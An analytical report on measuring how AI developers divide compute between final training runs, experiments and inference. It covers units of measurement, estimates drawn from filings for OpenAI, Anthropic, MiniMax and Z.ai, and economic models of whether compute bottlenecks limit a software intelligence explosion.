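Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, so its size relative to OpenAI depends on the unit. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. At the end of that year, it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity and 68% of its H100 equivalents. Cheaper chips may explain part of the gap between the spending percentage and the other two. Timing may also explain some of it, since spending covers the whole year and the other two figures are for its last day.

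### Operations

Training compute thresholds are measured in operations, as is C in the formula for effective compute. Operations are also easy to calculate for a pretraining run such as Beam's, and the total is the same whichever chips are used.

Outside pretraining, operations are much harder to count. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of large internal clusters at Nvidia, where utilisation figures were missing for 80% of the chip-hours because each team has to add the measurement to its own software. Some of the available figures were badly wrong. For one job on 288 chips, software reported 54% utilisation, making the job look like one of the most efficient on the clusters, but counters built into the chips showed 26%. The software had overlooked a step that shrinks the data before most of the calculation, so it overcounted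 the operations about threefold.

Pedersen and colleagues propose measuring utilisation with the chip's built-in counters instead of the usual software figure. The counters record how much of the time the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits are busy, which is then adjusted for clock speed to give utilisation. This method requires no knowledge of the model. It also counts recomputation, which the software figure leaves out and a split should include. Across 608 training jobs, the two methods differed by 6 percentage points on average, which is a lot when typical utilisation was 25%, although the software caused some of the largest gaps.

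Converting utilisation to operations also requires knowing the number format. An H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format doubles or halves the answer. Developers increasingly mix formats within a run. In one Nvidia run on 6,144 chips, engineers switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit alone. The chips performed about as many operations per second as before, but utilisation rose because the peak speed was lower.

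Even a perfect count of operations would give little weight to inference. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training on it, according to *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026). But generation is slow for the amount of arithmetic it involves, because the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. A chip in this situation can look busy while its arithmetic utilisation falls, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains.

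Generating attempts took 71% of the chip-hours that Morrison and colleagues measured for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, but would account for only 25% of the operations if the model learned once from every token it generated. This estimate uses the earlier figures of two for generation and six for learning, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses for reinforcement learning. It leaves out the further two that the paper adds if a second model checks the output. AI agents doing research could likewise occupy a large share of a developer's chips but account for a very small share of its operations.

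Some common tools leave generation out when they measure utilisation. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the utilisation reported by VERL, a widely used program for reinforcement learning, covers only the updates to the model. *ThunderSync* (2026) similarly excludes from utilisation both the operations that generate attempts and the chips that perform them. This matters more as reinforcement learning grows. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or some 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining. About four or five chips were running the model for every one updating it. Reflection AI lists utilisation for earlier stages of training but not for reinforcement learning, so an outsider can estimate that stage's chip-hours but not its operations.

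### The same year in different units

Suppose that final training runs take 10% of a developer's spending and achieve 35% utilisation, while everything else averages 15%. If all the chips are alike and cost the same, operations are proportional to spending times utilisation:

| | Share of spending and chip-hours | Utilisation | Spending × utilisation | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10% | 35% | 3.5 | 21% |
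| Everything else | 90% | 15% | 13.5 | 79% |

Both figures are correct, but a government that received 10% one year and 21% the next would think final training's share of compute had doubled.

Always measuring in operations wouldn't prevent false trends either, because utilisation changes. If final runs dropped to 18% utilisation, their share of operations would fall from 21% to 12% even if they used the same share of chips. A drop like this is realistic, since Beam's utilisation fell from 21% in steady pretraining to 14% in a later stage with longer documents, and to 8% with very long ones. A developer that put more effort into the later stages would seem to be doing less final training than it was.

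### Shares, totals and periods

Shares can mislead in any unit if the totals are missing. If R&D compute stays at 70 units while external inference grows from 30 to 90, the R&D share falls from 70% to 44% even though research hasn't shrunk. If both double, the R&D share stays at 70%, and readers can't tell that research has grown.

The choice of denominator has a similar effect. In the worked example, final training takes 18 units, which is 18% of all compute and 26% of R&D compute. When external inference grows to 90 units, final training falls to 11% of all compute but stays at 26% of R&D compute. R&D compute is the better denominator for judging whether a developer is moving from large training runs towards research, because customer demand doesn't affect it. Total compute is useful because it includes the chips now serving customers, some of which the developer could switch to research.

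Developers may not agree on what belongs in that total. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for some of their own customers. Anthropic pays for these chips, but before 2026 OpenAI didn't pay for the ones Microsoft used this way. Epoch AI thinks how it counts this compute could change its estimates for the two companies by 10–25%. A developer may be unable to move these chips to research, so reports should probably list them on a separate line.

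Final runs are also spread unevenly over time, so their share of compute depends on the reporting period. If a developer uses 20 units for R&D every quarter, and one quarter each year includes a 12-unit final run, final training is 60% of R&D compute in that quarter, zero in the other three, and 15% over the year. Annual figures can jump too. If a run planned for December slips to January and the next December's run goes ahead on time, the first year shows no final training and the second shows 30%. Quarterly figures are still useful because readers can add them up over longer periods, but readers also need the start and end dates of each large run.

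The figures should also cover work done during the period rather than capacity on its last day. OpenAI's electrical capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, the year-end figure was about 70% above the average for the year.

### Which units to report

The best basis for a split is probably chip-hours, listed by chip type and category, with totals. Developers can take them from job logs, the categories add up, and inference counts in proportion to the chips it occupies. The government, rather than each developer, should convert them to H100 equivalents using one published table, and can then recalculate earlier quarters if the table changes.

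Developers should also report operations, along with the number format, for each final training run and each large abandoned run. Operations are easiest to count for these runs, and readers can't tell from chip-hours alone whether a run was larger or just less efficient. With both figures, they can work out utilisation. Asking for operations in every category would mostly produce guesses, at least until developers widely use hardware counters.

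Dollars are less useful for measuring the split itself, but an annual total in dollars would help a government compare the report with a company's accounts. Developers need to state which unit they use. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but Epoch AI couldn't tell whether that meant half of the electricity, the money or the computing capacity.

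## What published figures show so far

Most published figures on the split are in dollars, because they come from documents written for investors. No large commercial developer seems to have published a full split. Outsiders have assembled partial splits for OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company's accounts sometimes show how compute was divided between R&D and serving customers, but the share of R&D compute that went to final training runs is always an outsider's estimate.

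### OpenAI in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors financial documents that journalists also saw. The Information and the New York Times reported that the company would spend $3 billion on training compute that year, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the research figure amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI based its estimate on these reports.

OpenAI may have spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024, because its accounts for that year may include only part of the cost. Epoch AI guessed that the company amortised the cost over two years, and doubled the figure to $2 billion. That brings R&D compute to $5 billion, out of a total of $6.8 billion. A different guess would change both numbers. Epoch AI's central estimate for the cost of final training runs is $480 million.

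| Assumed schedule | R&D compute | R&D share of all compute | Final runs' share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year (no spreading) | $4 billion | 69% | 12% |
| Two years (Epoch AI's guess) | $5 billion | 74% | 10% |
| Three years | $6 billion | 77% | 8% |
| Five years | $8 billion | 82% | 6% |

Doubling also assumes that none of the $1 billion was for earlier years. If part of it was a delayed charge for 2023 research, OpenAI spent less than $2 billion on research compute in 2024.

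The documents predate the end of the year, so the last-quarter figures are projections. Epoch AI checked the totals against other evidence. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and made a large loss, which fits compute spending of around $6 billion. Inference at $1.8 billion would leave a plausible margin of about 50%. These checks would reveal a badly wrong total, but not whether R&D compute was $4 billion or $6 billion. The inference figure presumably leaves out the cost of the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. If those chips added $1 billion, the R&D share would fall from 74% to 64%.

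For final training runs, Epoch AI added up the estimated costs of the models OpenAI released or announced between roughly April 2024 and March 2025. The window starts and ends later than the spending because a model comes out some time after its training. Most of the cost was for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI knew more about the cluster that trained it than about the number of operations, so it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the price of chip time:

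| Input | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate |
| Days | 90 | 165 | The run probably began in May and ended in September |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | A typical market price of about $2 |

The low figures are 10th percentiles, meaning Epoch AI saw a 10% chance that the true value was lower, and the high figures are 90th percentiles. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which give a cost of $390 million. The run would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end, but the three errors are unlikely to all be that large in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is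 an 80% chance that the cost was between about $200 million and $750 million. GPT-4.5 alone would then account for 4–15% of the $5 billion.

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars. It estimated that GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT for most of 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 30% utilisation and the same price, a run in the middle of that range would cost about $45 million. The estimate for the video model Sora Turbo runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and a run at the top of that range would cost around $200 million. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the model they started from.

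GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total, so the result depends heavily on its release date, late February 2025. If OpenAI had released it in April, it would have missed the window, and final runs would have been about 2% of R&D compute instead of 10%, even though OpenAI would have used its chips the same way in 2024.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in early January 2026. Each had to publish a prospectus describing its finances to potential investors, and both prospectuses included spending on R&D compute. Most of the two companies' models are also public, which makes their final training runs easier to estimate than OpenAI's.

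With their one-quarter lag between spending and release, Denain and Wu arrived at these shares:

| Company | Period of spending | Models released | R&D compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | January to December 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

In dollars, that is about $32 million of final training runs at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai.

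Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run by converting operations to dollars with the usual formula. They didn't know the utilisation or the price of chip time, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. In most draws, pretraining utilisation was between 15% and 35% and an hour of chip time cost between $1.50 and $3. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain each estimate is.

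In each repetition, Denain and Wu applied the same utilisation and price to every model, reasoning that both mostly reflect market conditions at the time. This choice is cautious because, if they had drawn separate values for each model, high costs for some would often have offset low costs for others, making the total look more certain than it was.

The largest uncertainty for MiniMax is the cost of the training compute for its video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax didn't disclose enough to calculate that compute, so Denain and Wu estimated its cost at a median of $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They put this at about 40% of the company's training compute for 2025. Dividing $18 million by $32 million gives 56%, but the medians of skewed estimates don't generally sum to the median of the total. They considered the estimate reasonable partly because Hailuo brought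 in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most commercially.

Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound, because they removed Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments that led to them. If experiments on Hailuo also took a third of R&D compute, the share for everything else would be about 18%. Either way, the gap between MiniMax and Z.ai is too uncertain to give much support to any explanation, including the idea that companies catching up with the leaders need fewer experiments.

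Denain and Wu also give inconsistent figures for the utilisation of reinforcement learning: 5–20% in their main text, but 1–10% in the appendix, which describes the simulation in more detail. If reinforcement learning makes up 10% of a model's training operations, using the middle of the appendix's range makes the whole run 44% more expensive than using the middle of the main text's. The published shares are probably based on the appendix's range, but Denain and Wu don't specify which they used.

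The R&D spending figures also have problems, even though they come from prospectuses. Z.ai's figure covers only fees to outside compute suppliers. The company also owns and leases some equipment and doesn't say how much of it went to R&D, so its R&D compute was higher than reported and the share used for final training runs was somewhat lower.

Epoch AI has published another breakdown from the same prospectuses. It puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for those three quarters plus the fourth quarter of 2024. At least one figure must be wrong unless they cover different costs.

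For Z.ai, the second breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025. Subtracting this from Denain and Wu's $216 million leaves only $33 million for the previous half-year. If spending grew that quickly, removing the one-quarter lag and matching models to spending in the same months would replace a low-spending quarter with a third high-spending one. R&D compute would rise to roughly $290 million, and the final runs' share would fall from 12% to 9%.

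Despite these uncertainties, final training runs were very probably a minority of R&D compute at all three companies. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, the top of its range, and MiniMax's other models cost their median estimates, final runs would make up about 48% of the company's R&D compute. For OpenAI, combining the highest cost estimate for GPT-4.5 with the smallest R&D total gives about a third. The estimates are too imprecise to say with confidence whether a given company's share was 8% or 16%.

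### Anthropic's filings

Before Anthropic decided to sell shares to the public, estimates of how it split its compute relied on press reports. Epoch AI used a December 2025 article in The Information, which reported that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year. Epoch AI treated all of this as spending on R&D compute.

It estimated the cost of inference indirectly. The article gave projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Those costs were therefore 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. R&D would be 60% of the $6.8 billion combined total for R&D and inference.

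Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, and the $2.7 billion inference figure has errors in both directions. It may be too high for compute alone, because direct costs usually include expenses such as customer support and payment fees. But companies can also record the cost of serving free users as marketing, and a calculation based on gross margin would miss that compute, even though it is external inference under any sensible definition.

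A company that wants to offer shares to the American public files a Form S-1 registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, covered the first half of the year. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, and the company had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* by 17 November. Because the contents changed between versions, quotations from the filing need to name the version.

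EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that total for the first half of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. The figures that follow come from the investment research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the amended filing.

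| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 172% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | 72% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

These figures allow a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. If Anthropic spent $6.8 billion over the whole year and $4.4 billion in the first nine months, it spent $2.4 billion in the last quarter. That is between the average of about $1.5 billion a quarter earlier in the year and the $3.4 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, also close to the projection. The estimated total fits these figures well, but they don't show whether Epoch AI divided it correctly.

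Anthropic's compute split for 2026 is not fully clear. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the first-half bill went to R&D and that less than a third is "estimated" to have served customers. The customer share therefore appears to be inferred rather than taken from a line in the accounts. Sacra warns that Anthropic's compute line includes spending beyond serving customers, and that comparing it with revenue doesn't establish a gross margin. It is safest to treat the $8.945 billion as the company's figure and the customer share as a journalist's estimate, unless that share can be traced to a table in the filing.

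A profit margin could give a similar estimate. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives an 85% margin in its headline. If that is a gross margin for the first half of 2026, serving customers cost 15% of $16.3 billion, or $2.4 billion. That would be 27% of the compute bill, which fits "less than a third". This estimate would have the same weaknesses as the one for 2025, including the treatment of free users.

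Even if both of Downing's shares are right, they don't have to add up to 100%, because a company may record some compute under sales or administration, for example when it offers free trials or when its lawyers use the model. Internal inference could therefore be spread over several parts of the accounts. Sacra's summary has a single line for compute and infrastructure, with no separate amount for internal inference or synthetic data.

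The third quarter also shows how prices can distort a comparison in dollars. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of that quarter's compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Total spending rose by 78% from the previous quarter. If the short-term compute cost twice the long-term price, and all of the second quarter's compute was bought at the long-term price, the amount of compute would have risen by only about a third.

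Securities filings are still a better source than leaked documents, because companies and their directors can face legal claims over false statements in them. But the cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Rijo notes that the statements for the first nine months of 2026 are also unaudited. Normally, only full-year accounts are fully audited.

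In the first amendment, Anthropic also tells investors that it may imminently meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Nobody could have learnt this from the cost figures, which combine compute spending on AI agents doing research with spending on very large training runs.

### OpenAI in 2025 and the latest totals

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public without a filing. The writer Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. These headline figures don't separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

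In September 2026, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That would put the 2025 budget at about $17 billion, which matches half of the $34 billion. The match is weak confirmation because OpenAI also rents chips from other companies and may pay Microsoft for things other than compute.

Epoch AI divides OpenAI's 2025 compute evenly between R&D and inference, which would put R&D at about $8 billion. By this split, OpenAI's R&D share fell from 74% to around 50% in a year, while its R&D spending rose by roughly two-thirds. The decline in share probably reflects customer demand more than research. Epoch AI says only that the 2025 split is based on reported figures, and no comparable estimate shows how much of the $8 billion went to final training runs.

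For other leading developers, even total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.0 to 2.5 million), and Meta Superintelligence Labs about 1.0 million (0.6 to 1.6 million). These ranges are wide because Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising, cloud customers and other products, and outsiders don't know how much goes to the AI laboratories. SpaceXAI's total is easier to estimate, at 615,000 (551,000 to 700,000). None of these figures separates compute used for R&D from compute used to serve customers.

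Spending is also growing so fast that small differences in timing affect the results. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You traces the company's spending from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Fourfold annual growth is about 41% a quarter, so an analyst who matches Anthropic's models to spending one quarter too early will underestimate R&D compute by nearly 30% and overstate the share used for final runs by about 41%.

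### Comparing the figures

Company accounts separate the costs of providing the service, research and development, sales, and administration. If a company also states how much of each cost was compute, as MiniMax and Z.ai did, readers can get a fair approximation of how its compute spending was split between R&D and external inference. OpenAI's investor documents gave similar figures, but included projections and an unexplained amortisation schedule.

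Within R&D, accounting rules give a company no reason to separate a final run from an abandoned one, or synthetic data from the experiments that used it, and investors mainly want to know what research cost. Outsiders can estimate the compute used in final runs if the developer publishes its models' size and training data, but not the compute used in experiments, synthetic data and internal inference. Together, those uses make up what is left of the R&D bill after subtracting the final runs. For OpenAI in 2024, that remainder was about $4.5 billion.

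The available figures, put side by side, look like this:

| Company and period | R&D share of R&D plus customer inference | Final runs' share of R&D | Source of the spending figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 9.6% | Press reports of investor documents, partly projected |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | No estimate | Reported figures |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | No estimate | 22.6% | Prospectus |
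| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 79% | No estimate | Prospectus |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | No estimate | 12.3% | Prospectus, outside suppliers only |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 95% | No estimate | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | No estimate | Press reports of projections |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | More than half of all compute | No estimate | Press estimate from the S-1 |

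Figures for R&D's share of compute cover more than one year only for OpenAI and Anthropic, and for both companies the method changed between years. OpenAI's share appears to have fallen. Anthropic's may have risen, if less than a third of its compute was used to serve customers in 2026 and most of the rest went to R&D. But Anthropic's 2025 figure comes from a projected margin, and its 2026 figure is a journalist's estimate of how to divide a bill that also covers infrastructure. The apparent rise could be due entirely to the change of source.

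Fewer figures have been published for final training runs. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai have one estimate each, all for different twelve-month periods, and Anthropic has none. To detect a shift from large training runs towards experiments, a government would need at least two figures for the same company, calculated in the same way, and nobody has published such a pair yet.

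## When experiments grow and final training runs do not

Suppose a government had two comparable figures for one developer, and they showed experiment compute growing quickly while compute for final training runs stayed level. If the developer's models kept improving, the obvious explanation would be better methods. Effective compute (E) is physical compute (C) multiplied by software efficiency (A), or E = C × A, so if C is flat, any rise in E has to come from A.

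The main evidence for this argument is that the final training run has not grown. Growth in experiments adds a plausible cause and perhaps an earlier warning, but it is weak evidence on its own, because a developer can triple its experiments and learn nothing.

### Two developers with the same chips

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each use 100 units of R&D compute in one year and 300 in the next. Alder puts all the extra compute into a bigger final run. Birch keeps its final run the same size and uses the extra compute for experiments.

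| | Both, first year | Alder, second year | Birch, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 20 | 220 | 20 |
| Experiments | 60 | 60 | 260 |
| Synthetic data and internal inference | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Experiments ÷ final run** | **3** | **0.27** | **13** |

Alder's C has grown 11-fold. If Alder kept its old methods and the two new models are equally capable, Birch's A must have grown 11-fold.

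The ratio in the bottom row is a reasonable indicator of the difference. For comparison, the published estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies about nine dollars of other R&D compute for every dollar of final training, although not all of the nine dollars went to experiments. The ratio also rises when final runs shrink, so readers need to see both of its parts as well as the result. It is only meaningful over a period long enough to include a large run.

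### How experiments and labour combine

Whether Birch's strategy can work depends on how far research is limited by chips and how far by thinking. Economists often describe two inputs of this kind with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

F = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

F is research output, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour by people and AI agents. All three equal 1 at the starting point. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter r, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other.

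r is easier to interpret when converted to the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising developer will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about s%. The two inputs are complements if s is below 1, meaning that a shortage of one holds back the other, and substitutes if s is above 1.

Take a = 0.5, keep K at 1 and raise L to 10. If s = 0.5, then r = −1 and F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. If s = 2, then r = 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3. The gap widens as labour grows:

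| Elasticity s | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

If s is 0.5, a developer could at most double its research output without more chips for experiments, no matter how many brilliant AI researchers it added.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

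People have argued about s mainly because it bears on the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software improves the systems, and progress accelerates without more chips. Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this feedback could overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The obvious objection is that a shortage of chips for experiments would stall the feedback.

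Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure s from the behaviour of AI companies. They put F into an equation for the growth of software efficiency:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a scaling constant, φ describes how existing progress affects the search for more, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, so that L grows with A. If s is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which earlier research on returns to software suggests is possible. If s is below 1, fixed experiment compute caps F, so growth becomes explosive only if φ alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because a human team of constant size could then also produce explosive growth.

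Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared each company's ratio of compute to staff with its ratio of wages to chip prices, and estimated s at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

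They then tried a version that replaces compute with the number of experiments a developer can run at close to the size of its final runs. Final runs grew so much over the decade that each such experiment became more expensive even as computation got cheaper. In this version, s was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without more large experiments.

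The two estimates lead to opposite predictions, and neither is firm. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the first estimate drops to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently.

A bigger problem is that nobody had published how much compute these companies used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not affect s, but if the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. The second estimate also controls for training compute, which they had used to calculate research compute, so only differences in staff numbers determine s.

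The missing variable is the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute, which is also the ratio in which Alder and Birch differ. Regular reports of how developers split their compute would provide it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, addresses the objection by reasoning about the formula instead of estimating it. It starts from an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that elasticity and a = 0.5, AI software could never progress more than about six times as fast as it does now, however many superhuman researchers worked on it. Estimates from across the economy give ceilings between 2 and 100 times the current pace.

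Forethought considers the lower ceilings implausible for AI. Abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and run smaller ones, options that a washing machine factory lacks. Economic studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an AI research workforce might grow by a factor of thousands. Over longer periods, companies also reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Forethought thinks r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts s between 0.83 and 1 and leaves room for a large acceleration before compute becomes the limit. Even so, it gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

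These ceilings depend heavily on a as well as r. With s at about 0.7, the ceiling is about 20 if a = 0.3, 6 if a = 0.5 and 2.4 if a = 0.7. If the developer minimises its costs, a equals compute's share of spending on the two inputs at the starting point. A compute split and a figure for researchers' pay would therefore narrow down a, even if s remained unknown.

The central disagreement is over what happens to experiments as software improves. If methods become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. K in the formula should then be replaced by A × K, so both inputs grow with A and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ greater than 1, whatever the value of s. This argument doesn't hold in Whitfill and Wu's second version, which assumes that experiments have to keep pace with the largest models. Better methods then make the experiments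 and the final runs more powerful by the same factor, so the number of large experiments a developer can run doesn't change.

Forethought replies that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips for a decade and researchers have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near the largest scale. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but it is weaker if much of the measured progress came from the growth of the training runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests.

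Later papers haven't settled the matter. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but they hold experiment compute constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83), and gets an explosion in 49% of simulations. But the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers as compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments can't stop the explosion in it.

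Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, concluded that the existing data and assumptions were too shaky, and that experiments would help most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, although both are among its authors. It suggests that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute they give teams, perhaps using AI agents for the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

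The managers would need very good judgement to tell the two cases apart, because with a = 0.5, doubling labour raises output by 33% if s = 0.5 and by 46% if s = 2. Asking about ten times the labour would separate them much better, but few managers have seen an increase anywhere near that large.

### What each case predicts for the experiment share

The same formula predicts how a developer will divide its research budget when AI makes labour cheap. If w is the price of a unit of labour and p the price of a unit of experiment compute, the cheapest combination satisfies:

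spending on experiments ÷ spending on labour = (a ÷ (1 − a))^s × (w ÷ p)^(s − 1)

Suppose a developer spends equally on experiments and research labour, and AI agents then make labour ten times cheaper. If s, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0.5, experiments rise from 50% of the research budget to 76%. If s is 2, they fall to 9%, because the developer shifts spending to the cheaper labour. AI labour also runs on chips, so much of the spending on it would appear in the compute split as internal inference.

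A rising experiment share best fits the case where a shortage of chips limits research. Progress may be software-led, because the gains come from better methods, but finding those methods still depends on hardware. A government could therefore slow such a developer by limiting its chips. In the substitutes case, limiting chips for experiments would have less effect, and the experiment share would be falling when software progress was fastest.

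Experiment compute could still grow in absolute terms in both cases, because more labour gives the developer a reason to move chips from final runs to experiments. With ten times the labour and K fixed, one more unit of experiment compute becomes 3.3 times as productive if s = 0.5 and 2.1 times as productive if s = 2.

### Other causes of the same pattern

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known case of a shrinking final run. It very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding. Over the same period, press reports projected that OpenAI's annual spending on R&D compute would rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

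The cause was a new training stage. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Then developers found ways to train models to reason with reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later stages could cut pretraining to $20 million and get the same performance without spending more on later stages. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more training material and more experiments, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

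A government watching the split would have been right to call this software-led progress, by the identity E = C × A, but wrong to expect the pattern to last. Tripling a $2 million stage costs only another $4 million, but the stage doesn't stay that small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale it up tenfold every four months, which would turn $2 million into $2 billion within a year. Epoch AI therefore expected final runs to start growing again, with GPT-6 probably using more compute than GPT-4.5. Reflection AI's Beam, which used over twice as many chip-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, shows how large the new stage had become by 2026.

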